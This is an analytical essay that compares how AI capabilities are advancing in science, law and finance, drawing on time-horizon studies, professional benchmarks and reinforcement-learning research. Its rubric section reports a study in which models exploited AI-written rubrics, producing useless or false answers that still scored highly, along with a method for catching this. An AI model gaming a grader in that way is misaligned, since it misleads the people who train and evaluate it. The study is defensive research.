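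But the 600 grades for legal work cover only about 120 examples, with five answers to each, and law is last in the table by only five points. It is reasonable to conclude that law was probably somewhat harder for these models than science or finance, but not that it will be the last field to change.

The sharp differences between job families' slopes mostly disappeared in the revision. In April, personal care had an unusually steep slope of −0.93, meaning that making a task ten times longer would lower success from 60% to 37%. In July, with nearly four times as many grades, its slope was −0.39, which would lower success only to 50%. The slopes that are statistically distinguishable from zero now range from −0.14 to −0.39. Much of the earlier spread was therefore probably noise from small samples.

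The slope for law in July was 0.07, which would mean that models did slightly better on longer legal tasks. But its standard error is 0.20, so the true slope could easily be zero or about as negative as the average. Law firms can't conclude from this that long assignments are as easy for AI as short ones.

Mertens and colleagues also compared models released before and after the start of 2025 on tasks both groups had attempted. The newer models did better by a similar amount in all but a few job families. This is the closest either study comes to measuring pace across professions. It suggests that fields improved at a similar rate from different starting points, but comparing two broad groups of models can't show whether fields improved with the same releases.

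Newer models also improved about equally on short and long tasks, but larger models had a bigger advantage over smaller ones on short tasks than on long ones.

### How far apart are the two slopes?

The two studies report their slopes in different units. METR's 0.6 is the fall in log-odds when task length doubles, while the MIT figures are for a tenfold increase. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so METR's slope implies a fall of 3.32 × 0.6, or about 2.0.

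Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of tasks of some length (a log-odds of 0.41). On tasks ten times longer, METR's slope would reduce its success rate to 17% (a log-odds of −1.59). The slope in the April version of the MIT study would reduce it to 52%, and the July slope to 53%.

Mertens and colleagues fitted their own curve to METR's data and got a gentler slope of −1.08, which would reduce success to 34%. Their slope may be gentler because a single curve fitted to models of very different abilities is flatter than each model's own curve. The slope for METR's data is therefore four to seven times as steep as the one in the July revision, depending on whose calculation is used.

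In METR's units, the July slope is only about 0.08 per doubling, and even the steepest job family in the revision, personal care, has a slope of only 0.12. METR excluded benchmarks on which most models had slopes below 0.25, so it would probably have excluded the MIT data. METR's conclusion that horizons are growing exponentially across fields therefore doesn't apply to the kind of work in the MIT survey, and the MIT results don't show that METR was wrong about software.

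### Why do they disagree?

In the MIT survey, the slope for computer and mathematical work is −0.29, almost the same as the average across all job families. METR's focus on software therefore doesn't explain why the slope is steeper in its data. The difference must come from how the studies chose, presented or graded software tasks.

Errors in estimated task lengths could flatten a slope. METR paid people to do most of its tasks and timed them, whereas workers in the MIT survey estimated how long a written example would take. Mertens and colleagues tested this by starting with a slope of −1.08 and adding random errors to the lengths. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5. Workers may well misjudge a task's length by a factor of two, but a typical error of 5.5 times seems unlikely, so errors probably explain some of the gap between the two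 slopes but not most of it.

The range of task lengths doesn't explain much either. METR included tasks that take people only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones changed the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a constant slope. He found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but increases steadily with length outside that range. Most tasks in the MIT survey take half an hour or more, and in METR's data difficulty rises steeply with length for such tasks.

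Lenient grading raises the success rate a lot but has little effect on the slope. In the April version, the best models of early 2024 had a 50% time horizon of about three hours when an answer only had to be minimally sufficient, and nine minutes when it had to be of average quality. The slope barely changed, from −0.31 to −0.30. Careless grading would flatten the slope. But if success really fell from 60% to 17%, graders would have to give the wrong verdict at random about 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, for the fall to look as small as it does in the July data.

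A more plausible worry is that graders missed more of the mistakes in longer work. A worker can check a restaurant bill line by line, but can't easily tell whether a leadership programme would work. Raising the pass mark wouldn't solve this, because the same person would still be judging the same answer. METR's automatic checks have problems too. In separate work, METR found that AI agents scored substantially lower when it graded their work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

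The design of the MIT tasks seems to be the best explanation. Mertens and colleagues think the most important difference may be that METR's tasks have more definite right answers, such as finding a particular bug. They also say length could matter more in tasks where each step depends on the last, because one serious mistake ruins the result and more steps mean more chances to make one. Extra length would do less harm if the steps are mostly independent or the task has few of them.

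The MIT examples probably shortened many of these chains of steps. Designing a leadership programme over a week might include interviewing managers, reading personnel records and rewriting the plan after objections. The model only had to write up to 700 words from a paragraph that already contained the facts. The researchers point out that the word limit should have hurt long tasks most, making the slope steeper. But graders who saw only a short answer may have expected less of it.

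Sample selection probably has the same effect. Much of the difficulty of a long legal or financial task lies in finding what matters in hundreds of pages, which can't fit into a 150-word example. The survey therefore had to leave out the long tasks that models are most likely to fail, while many short tasks would fit easily. Neither study tested this directly by giving models the same assignments twice, once with a summary of the facts and once with the original files.

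### How much warning would each slope give?

Time horizons double every 2.7 months in the MIT survey, compared with about every four months in METR's software series. When task length barely affects success, a small improvement lets a model reach the same success rate on much longer tasks, so its time horizon grows quickly. The shorter doubling time therefore does not mean that AI is improving faster at the tasks in the survey.

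We can compare the actual rates of improvement by multiplying the number of doublings in a year by the drop in log-odds each time task length doubles. The product is the yearly rise in log-odds on tasks of a fixed length. The MIT column uses the July fit for the best models, which has a slope of −0.31 per tenfold increase in length.

| | METR's software tasks | MIT survey tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds when length doubles | 0.6 | 0.09 |
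| Time for the horizon to double | 4 months | 2.7 months |
| Yearly rise in log-odds at a fixed length | 1.8 | 0.41 |
| Time to go from 20% to 80% success | 1.5 years | 6.7 years |

For an organisation whose work resembles METR's tasks, AI would therefore go from failing at most tasks to completing most of them in about a year and a half. Going from 50% to 80% success would take about nine months, compared with about 3.4 years for work like the tasks in the MIT survey. These figures assume that past trends and slopes continue, so the difference between the two kinds of work is more reliable than the individual estimates.

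A shallow slope also makes time horizons unstable. In the April version of the MIT study, the best models in the second quarter of 2024 could do tasks of about three hours with 50% success. The coefficients in the July revision imply about 30 hours for the same quarter. Yet the estimated success rate on 90-minute tasks differs by only about eight percentage points between the two versions. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate at a fixed task length, and an organisation with similar work should do the same.

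The slope for a law firm or a bank probably depends on the assignment. Writing a short memo from agreed facts resembles the MIT examples, so AI would probably improve at it gradually. Reviewing every contract in an acquisition is more like METR's software tasks, because an early misreading can spoil the final report. AI could have little success with such reviews for years, then improve so quickly that a firm has only a year or two to adapt.

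Mertens and colleagues think a rising tide makes it less likely that individual workers will be caught off guard. But the average over thousands of tasks could rise smoothly even if AI mastered each task suddenly, at different times. In that case, someone who spends most of the week on one kind of task could still get very little warning. The survey has only one or two examples of each task, with five models' answers to each, which is too few to show whether success on any particular task rose gradually or jumped.

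## How do science, law and finance compare?

The evidence doesn't yet reliably rank science, law and finance. When models get a short task with all the facts they need, they do about as well in law as in finance. In the MIT survey, which used tasks of this kind, law came five or six points behind science and finance. When models have to find the facts in a large collection of files and get credit only for complete work, almost all of them have scored zero in both law and finance, although the same models could do some scientific tasks of similar length.

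Much of this contrast probably comes from the tests. Scores on a law test and a finance test can differ by 40 points for reasons unrelated to either field, so the most useful comparisons use the same models and the same kind of marking in both fields.

### Short tasks with the facts supplied

OpenAI's GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's. Epoch AI explains that it covers 44 occupations, the highest-earning mostly digital ones in each of the nine sectors with the largest share of US GDP. OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from people with over 14 years' experience on average, and published 220 of them. The tasks are based on real work products, such as a legal brief or an engineering blueprint. An expert compares two unlabelled answers to a task, one from the model and one from a person, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

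GPT-5.2, from December 2025, won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, won or tied 83%, according to Techzine. A model can win with a flawed answer if the person's answer is worse, so GPT-5.4 didn't necessarily do 83% of the tasks correctly. The experts' preferences were also fairly noisy. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks.

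Both percentages are averages over all 44 occupations, so they don't show whether lawyers or financial analysts lost more ground. Splitting the public tasks by occupation wouldn't help much, because each occupation has only five and a single result would move its score by 20 points.

OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, a harder internal test with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol. These gains can't be added to GPT-5.4's 83% because they come from a different test. They also combine finance with consulting and design, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement.

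Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* (PRBench) gives law and finance separate scores. 182 professionals wrote 600 finance questions and 500 legal ones, and about 30% of the questions are conversations that add context step by step. Each question has 10 to 30 marking criteria, weighted from −10 to +10, so that harmful advice loses marks. An AI model, o4-mini, marks the answers. Its marks matched those of human experts 80.2% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other (79.6%).

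Scale AI also picked out the hardest half of the questions. At launch in 2025, the best three models scored almost the same in both fields:

| Model (hardest half of PRBench) | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 36% |
| o3 | 35% | 35% |

Scale AI chose these questions because they were hard, and a different cut-off in either field would have changed the gap between law and finance, so the scores don't show that the two fields are about equally difficult for AI. The models rank in the same order in both columns, which fits the idea of a general ability, though three models from one company are weak evidence for it.

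PRBench also shows how successive models did in finance. These scores, from March 2026, appear to cover all 600 finance questions:

| Developer | Successive models | Finance scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 35.2%, 46.2%, 53.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 38.9%, 39.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | 51.1%, 46.3% |

AI's apparent progress in finance depended on which developer's models one followed. Anthropic's improved quickly, Google's stalled and OpenAI's got worse. The best score from any developer rose by only two percentage points, from GPT-5's 51.3% in August 2025 to Opus 4.6's 53.3% in February 2026.

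GPT-5.2 Pro's lower score may not mean it is worse at finance than its predecessor. PRBench gives marks for explaining how the model reached its answer, and Scale AI found that models often reached correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. A newer model that explains less could therefore lose marks without making more mistakes. Opus 4.5 was also tested with extended reasoning and Opus 4.6 without it. Still, these scores are a reason not to assume that each new flagship model improves in every field.

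### Industry indices with the same ingredients

In July 2026 Artificial Analysis published six indices for professional fields, including law, finance and accounting, and engineering. Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, came first in all six and in Artificial Analysis's older indices for coding and agentic work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that rankings below the top models varied considerably by field.

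At first sight, these indices offer what the studies of correlated scores lacked: the same models, tested in several professions, release after release. But a model's legal index and its finance index mostly come from the same benchmarks. Artificial Analysis publishes the weights, which in the current version are:

| Component | Weight in finance | Weight in law | Weight in common |
|---|---|---|---|
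| Long office projects | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Knowledge of the field | 25% | 30% | – |
| General reasoning | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Avoiding made-up claims | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Using business software | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Reading long documents | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 65% |

About two thirds of each index therefore comes from the same benchmarks at the same weight, though Artificial Analysis may vary the questions by field in some of them. A new model that scored 10 points higher on the office projects and the same on everything else would gain 3 points on the finance index and 2.5 on the legal index, even if it had learned nothing about law or finance.

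The indices will therefore tend to show fields advancing together whether or not they do. They are reasonable for choosing a model, because lawyers and accountants share many skills. A forecaster would learn more from the "knowledge of the field" scores alone, since that component clearly differs by subject. None of the six indices covers science, although science tests make up 20% of the engineering index.

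### One model, three verdicts

Vals AI's tests show how much the choice of test matters. In Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, dated 6 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led 73 models on Finance Agent v2 with 65.40%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came second with 61.44%. Both models also have scores on the two legal tests from the first section:

| Model | Finance Agent v2 | LegalBench | Harvey's private legal tasks |
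|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.40% | 88.30% | 27.08% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.44% | 86.99% | 12.08% |

Gemini 4 Argon's score on LegalBench is 23 points above its finance score, but its score on Harvey's legal tasks is 38 points below it, so whether the model appears better at law or finance depends on the legal test. Gemini 3.8 Flash is close behind Argon on the finance test and LegalBench but completes fewer than half as many of Harvey's tasks. A bank could reasonably buy Flash, the cheaper model, based on the finance scores, but a law firm that relied on the same scores might regret it.

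Strict marking doesn't always produce low scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports. One question was how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. The same model got full credit on only 15.0% of tasks in Artificial Analysis' version of Harvey's legal test. Getting one definite figure right five times is evidently easier for it than producing one legal document with nothing missing. This is a difference between tasks more than between professions, because lawyers also look up single facts and financial analysts also write long reports.

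Legal scores also depend on the software around the model. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (November 2026) describes a configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra with a legal search index and instructions for researching a question and weighing authorities. It got full credit on 20.8% of Harvey's 120 tasks, or about 25. The ordinary version of the same model got full credit on 18.

On Vals AI's Legal Research Bench, Astra for Law rose from about 46% to 53.8% in less than two months, counting only answers that passed every check. OpenAI had expanded the search index by over a third since September and released a new underlying model, but it doesn't say how much each contributed. OpenAI has also made law a research priority and given it a dedicated team, so these gains don't show what happens in a field that developers are ignoring.

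### When the model has to find the facts

SemiAnalysis, a company that researches chips and AI, designed GDPx as a successor to GDPval. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that a benchmark should concentrate on the fields where the most capable models will earn the most money, rather than follow each sector's share of the economy. They therefore left out government, real estate and insurance. Their 11 fields include law, finance, biology, materials science, software engineering and chip design, and the *GDPx* site lists 206 tasks.

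In the finance example, the model joins a simulated private equity deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The model has to find what it needs in about 2,000 files, whereas GDPval tasks come with all the necessary information. Under30CEO reports that the usual time limit is eight hours, that each model gets three attempts at a task, and that every field counts equally toward the overall score.

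Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at the test's launch, with 12.0%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. Opus 5.5 was best at quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design, Carbon at biology and software engineering, and Astra at materials science and at AI research aimed at improving AI itself. Every model scored zero in law, and only Carbon scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report on the launch.

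Those zeros pull the overall scores down. If Opus 5.5 scored zero in two of 11 equally weighted fields, its overall average of 12.0% implies an average of about 14.7% in the other nine (12.0 × 11/9), so it was failing most tasks in science and engineering too. Finance does differ from the rest on this test, but only by the difference between zero and very low scores.

Law and finance probably differ from the other fields more because of how tasks are graded than because of their length or the searching they require. Length and searching can't fully explain the difference, because GDPx also sets long tasks in simulated workplaces in fields where models do score. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) state in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that law and finance use all-or-nothing grading by default. As with Harvey's tasks, a model can meet most of the requirements and still get no credit.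 A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 40 requirements would get full credit only about 1.5% of the time.

A score of zero could therefore come from a model that nearly always misses a few details, or from one that has no idea how to value a company. The difference matters to an investment firm because the first model could already save its staff a lot of work. Results from a related test, AA-Briefcase, suggest that both kinds of failure occur. The test, which provides the "long office projects" in the industry indices, gives models projects with thousands of emails, chat messages and other files. In June 2026, The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on just 3% of tasks. Stronger models tended to meet the obvious requirements but miss details that they could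 find only by combining several sources. Other failures went well beyond missed details, with no model meeting even half of the criteria on 31 of the 91 tasks.

Partial grading is one way to tell these cases apart. Kan and colleagues used it in a second version of their November leaderboard because all-or-nothing marking gave so little information about law and finance. OpenAI's models still came first, which suggests that models that all score zero under all-or-nothing marking do differ in how much of the work they get right. However, this version also leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so the change in a model's overall score doesn't show how much partial grading added. A law firm also can't use this overall ranking to judge how close models are to finishing a legal task.

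The small number of tasks is another reason for caution, since GDPx averages about 19 per field. A model that could complete 5% of such legal tasks would still have a 38% chance of failing all 19. The zeros in law make a high success rate very unlikely, especially since 20 models took the test, but they don't rule out a rate of 5% for any one model.

### Who wrote the tasks, and who refused them

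Fourteen outside companies supplied the tasks, and Tamindir points out that they sell training data to AI developers. They have a commercial interest in showing that current models fail, because a low score in law gives developers a reason to buy legal training data. The tasks may still be fair, since Under30CEO reports that SemiAnalysis accepted only companies whose work passed its quality checks on the first try. But a developer that buys from one of these companies might also train its models on similar tasks, which would make a later rise in their scores harder to interpret.

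The arrangement also makes it hard to compare fields. Chakra supplied all the legal tasks, Living Context supplied all the finance tasks, and LatchBio supplied the biology tasks. If Chakra aims for harder tasks than LatchBio does, law will look harder than biology. To separate the effect of the profession from the effect of the supplier, SemiAnalysis would need at least two companies in each field, as it already has for chip design and materials science.

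Refusals distort the comparison in the other direction, mainly in science. Some models have safety classifiers, separate programs which block requests that might help someone build a weapon or attack a computer. When a classifier blocks a harmless biology task, the model gets no credit for it. Kan and colleagues think Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology at launch probably because its classifiers were weaker. In November they gave the same explanation for Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model. GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first at launch instead of third if the comparison had excluded cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields where classifiers sometimes intervened.

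A biology score on GDPx therefore partly measures what a developer allows. That may be the right measure for a company that wants to use the public version of a model. But a developer could raise the score overnight by loosening a classifier, without improving the model, and someone forecasting capability could mistake this for a breakthrough. The change can also be hard to see from outside. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker classifiers than GPT-6 Astra, but the model itself refuses tasks that the older classifiers blocked.

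### Science from exam question to research project

In science, the equivalent of the gap between exams and client work is the gap between questions with known answers and open questions.

AI has advanced furthest on closed problems, where the tester already has the correct answer. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Research mathematicians find these problems very hard, but someone has already solved each one, so the score measures how well a model solves well-defined problems, not whether it can produce new mathematics.

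Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set tests AI on unsolved mathematics problems, which have no answer key. It is named after Paul Erdős, a mathematician famous for posing such problems. Solving one problem in 20 would be a modest score but also a new mathematical result, so a drop from 98% on another test to 5% on this one should not be read as a loss of ability. Law and finance have no close equivalent, because a competent professional could usually handle a client's file even though it is new.

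Protein design falls somewhere between the two, because scientists don't know the best design in advance but can check a proposal with computer models and laboratory tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that general-purpose models designed new protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and code. An internal research model matched or beat specialised biology models on many tasks. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five different targets, though specialised models had helped supply sequences and choose which candidates to test. The models were still clearly weak at predicting complete protein structures. This is OpenAI's own account, but it suggests that these models can do more in biology than their GDPx scores show.

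Biologists who followed only specialised protein models could have missed a general model that was starting to do similar work. The general model's mathematics scores alone would not have shown which protein tasks it could do.

Checking a result takes longer when it requires a laboratory test. In October 2026 Vals AI described how agents running Claude Opus 5.5 searched for an unusual magnet, one with no overall magnetism but with electrons still sorted by spin at room temperature. The agents designed a compound that looked ideal in their calculations, but further calculations suggested that it might be hard to make. They then identified a second candidate, which chemists had first made in 1999. Both remain candidates until somebody tests them in a laboratory, so even a correct discovery might not show up in a capability score for months.

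Whole research projects are harder still, because the researcher also has to decide what to try and what the results mean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result.

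Two projects in one field can't establish a success rate, and both models predate September 2026. The authors may also have judged the agents' results against the solution they had found themselves. But it is plausible that the agents could do the work that a program can check and fell short on the work that needs an experienced researcher's judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found something similar with newer models. None of the six she tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own research met the standard for an employee, including the two rated highest on Epoch's general index.

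So "AI in science" can mean 98% or nothing accepted, and a forecaster has to say which kind of science the forecast is about.

### Did the fields improve with the same release?

GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, is the best recent test case. Nine days later, Kan and colleagues reported that it scored 19.3% on GDPx, about twice GPT-6 Astra's 9.6%. Claude Fable 5.2 also roughly doubled its predecessor's score, from 8.5% to 16.4%. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 6.2 points on GDPval v2 and 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional assignments. Astra for Law improved in the same period.

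This looks like broad progress, but law and finance may not have contributed to the jump on GDPx. If both had stayed at zero, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have scored 19.3% overall if its average in the other nine fields had risen from 11.7% to 23.6%. Progress was also uneven. Kan and colleagues rated GPT-6.2 Astra the best model overall but bad at software engineering, a field developers have worked on for years.

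OpenAI also chose which results to publish. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (thezvi, 2026) lists nine benchmarks in the launch graphs. Two are science tests and one is Harvey's legal test, but none is only about finance. So an outsider could easily mistake a lack of published finance results for a lack of progress in finance.

The table summarizes the results for the three fields. "Rate" means how fast scores improved, "timing" means whether fields improved with the same release, and a dash marks missing evidence.

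| Source | Science level | Law level | Finance level | Rate | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, models up to August 2025 | 54.8% | 49.8% | 55.6% | Newer models gained similar amounts in most job families | – |
| GDPval, GPT-5.4, March 2026 | – | – | – | Losses to professionals fell from 29.1% to 17% across all 44 occupations | – |
| PRBench, hardest half, GPT-5 Pro, 2025 | – | 37% | 39% | Best finance score on the full set rose two points in six months; law – | Finance scores rose, fell or stayed flat, depending on the developer |
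| Artificial Analysis' indices, July 2026 | – | Claude Fable 5 first | Claude Fable 5 first | – | Shared benchmarks make joint jumps likely |
| Vals AI, Gemini 4 Argon, October and November 2026 | – | 88.30% or 27.08% | 65.40% | – | – |
| OpenAI on GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Matches specialised models on many protein tasks | 20.8% on Harvey's tasks with legal search | – | Legal research rose from about 46% to 53.8% in under two months | Gains in law and in mixed professional work around one release |
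| GDPx at launch, November 2026 | Above zero in biology and materials science | 0% for every model | 0% for every model but one | Best overall score rose from 12.0% to 19.3% in under a month; by field – | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 98% on closed problems | – | – | – | – |
| Kirgis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | Neither of two research results accepted | – | – | – | – |

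## Why do some fields advance before others?

How early a field advances seems to depend more on how easily developers can train a model for it than on how hard people find the work. Fields tend to advance early when a program can check the answers, when developers buy expert tasks to train on, when the work needs little private information, and when skills from mathematics and programming carry over. These conditions favor computational science over finance and, less clearly, finance over law.

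### Training on answers that a program can check

Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, contrasts the imitation of human text in pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems. When the answers are checkable, a common version works like this:

1. Developers collect problems with known answers.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem.
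3. A program gives an attempt 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
4. The program subtracts the average score for that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt ends up with +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25.
5. An algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.
6. The process repeats with more problems.

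Cheap checking matters because training takes so many attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran 200 training steps with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, or about 1.6 million attempts in total. A program can mark that many mathematics answers very cheaply. A lawyer who spent ten minutes checking each attempt would need about 137 years of full-time work.

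The model also has to succeed sometimes to learn. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all get the average score, so the model learns nothing from them. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 16 on about 85% of problems. All-or-nothing grading would therefore be a poor way to train models in law and finance, where almost every model scored zero under it on GDPx.

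Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Karpathy, an AI researcher, likewise calls verifiability the most predictive feature of what AI can learn. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he adds that the model must be able to start again and make many attempts. These rules of thumb are useful, but they don't predict when AI will learn a task, and they apply to tasks more than to whole professions. In law, for example, a program can check whether a cited case exists, but not whether an argument would persuade a judge.

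Using a second AI model to check answers helps less when checking requires the same knowledge as answering. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found larger gains from AI checkers on mathematics and logic puzzles such as Sudoku than on other tasks. A model can check a completed Sudoku grid without knowing how to solve the puzzle, but it can't easily spot another model's mistake about the deadline for a legal claim if it doesn't know the deadline itself.

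### Rubrics for work with no answer key

Developers can extend this training to law and finance with a rubric, a list of things an answer should include and mistakes it should avoid, each worth points. An AI model scores each attempt against the rubric, and the score replaces the 1 or 0 in the steps above. Partial credit lets the model being trained learn from an incomplete answer.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, used both kinds of reward to train models for Chinese law. The training had five stages:

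| Legal task | What the model was rewarded for |
|---|---|
| Reciting a statute | Matching the official wording |
| Finding the statutes that apply to a case | Listing the right statutes and few wrong ones |
| Analyzing a case | Choosing the right answer from 16 |
| Predicting a judgment | Agreeing with the real judgment, with sentences and fines correct to within 10% |
| Drafting a legal document | Meeting a rubric |

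Only the last stage needed a rubric, so much legal work can be graded against an answer key. These keys are imperfect, because a court could reasonably have decided a case differently and because reciting statutes is a small part of a lawyer's job.

An incomplete rubric can train a model to write worse answers. Suppose a rubric for a legal memo gives 8 points for mentioning the claim's deadline, 6 for the governing law and 6 for likely defenses. A useful memo that gives the correct deadline and governing law but omits the defenses scores 14 out of 20, or 70%. A useless memo that only mentions that all three issues "need careful attention" scores 100%. The average score is 85%, so training would make the useless memo more likely and the useful one less likely.

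Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* that nearly 99% of tasks with AI-written rubrics were open to this kind of exploitation. They collected 12,147 exploits from medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks. About a third contained false statements that the rubric didn't penalize, and another third exploited loosely worded criteria.

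They test each rubric before using it by trying to exploit it. One copy of a model is given the rubric and writes the most useless answer it can that still scores well. Another copy writes an honest answer without the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't score at least 20 percentage points higher, the system adds criteria that only the honest answer meets, or penalties that only the useless one incurs. In the example above, adding 10 points for stating the exact deadline would give the useful memo 80% and the useless one 67%. The 13-point gap would still be too small, so the system would revise the rubric again.

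Repairing rubrics made a large difference in medicine. After training on AI-written tasks, a 27-billion-parameter model improved by 1.8 points on a test written by doctors if the tasks kept their original rubrics, and by 14.2 points with the full repair system. The system stops after two repairs and uses the task anyway, so some bad rubrics remain. It also can't add a point of law that is missing from both the honest answer and the model repairing the rubric, which is one reason developers still pay experts.

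### Expert data and simulated workplaces

After field-specific training, Li and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model outscored GPT-5, from August 2025, on questions from China's legal qualification exam. They trained it first on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 60% of them from legal texts, then on 500,000 worked examples, mostly legal, and finally on the five stages above. The model scored 52.6% with worked examples alone, 56.4% with the legal texts added, and 62.4% after reinforcement learning. The standard model of the same size scored 44.6%, and GPT-5 scored 59.4%.

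A small model can beat a much more general one on a legal exam if someone pays to train it in law. This fits the contingent view, that developers have to pay for progress in each field separately. But two large general models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, scored higher than the small legal model.

Developers also buy or build RL environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practice a task and get a score. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) describes startups that build virtual offices with an email inbox, a Slack account, a web browser and coding tools. Meta has begun recording its employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to train agents. Neither this study nor Epoch AI breaks down developers' spending by field, so we can't yet use spending to predict whether law or finance will advance first.

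Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink estimated how feasible this training would be for 17,951 work tasks. They had an AI model rate each task on eight features, including how easy it is to verify and to simulate. Computer and mathematical jobs averaged 56.1 out of 100, and business and financial jobs 50.4. Microbiologists ranked lower than they do on other measures of AI exposure. The researchers attribute this to features such as physical work and settings that are hard to simulate. Two other AI models gave very similar ratings, but all three could be wrong about a job in the same way.

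More realistic environments don't necessarily teach skills that transfer better. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents in one simulated environment and tested them in others. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, helped agents more in a simulated science laboratory than training on ALFWorld, a more realistic simulation of household tasks. Skills transferred better from environments that required more planning and gave the agent more information. A detailed simulation of a law firm might therefore teach fewer transferable skills than its realism suggests, though the study didn't train agents on legal work.

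The amount of data may matter more in law and finance than in mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,000 training prompts were enough for most of the gain on tasks with checkable answers, but that models kept improving at open-ended conversation as the researchers added prompts. If legal advice is more like conversation than mathematics, a developer would need to keep buying data for it.

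### Work that depends on private context

A model can't learn from public text what a client told a lawyer on the phone, or how much risk an investment committee will accept. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink count the need for such information against a task, because one of their eight features is whether the model can observe what it needs to know.

Li and colleagues point out that published legal judgments are written after the fact for other professionals and often omit steps such as working out what the dispute is about. They therefore turned senior lawyers' methods into explicit procedures with the lawyers' help, then used a large model to generate step-by-step reasoning for training. Published valuations in finance likewise rarely record the assumptions that analysts tried and rejected.

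Private context is the least tested of the four causes, and it may delay the use of models more than it delays their capabilities. A model that does poor work because it hasn't seen the client's files may do good work once it has access to them, with no further training. An organization can test this on its own work more easily than a developer can.

### What does mathematics training do for science?

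Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 open models trained for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had improved little elsewhere. If training in mathematics made models better at everything, it would matter much less which other fields developers paid for.

Researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pre-trained model without the usual post-training, on mathematics alone. They trained one version to imitate a larger model's worked solutions and another with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The original model scored 29.7% on programming. Imitation lowered that score to 21.9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6%.

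Cheng and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with the same source of mathematics problems on two models. Gemma 3 had already been through post-training:

| Test (score before → after) | Huan, Qwen3-14B | Cheng, Qwen3-14B | Cheng, Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
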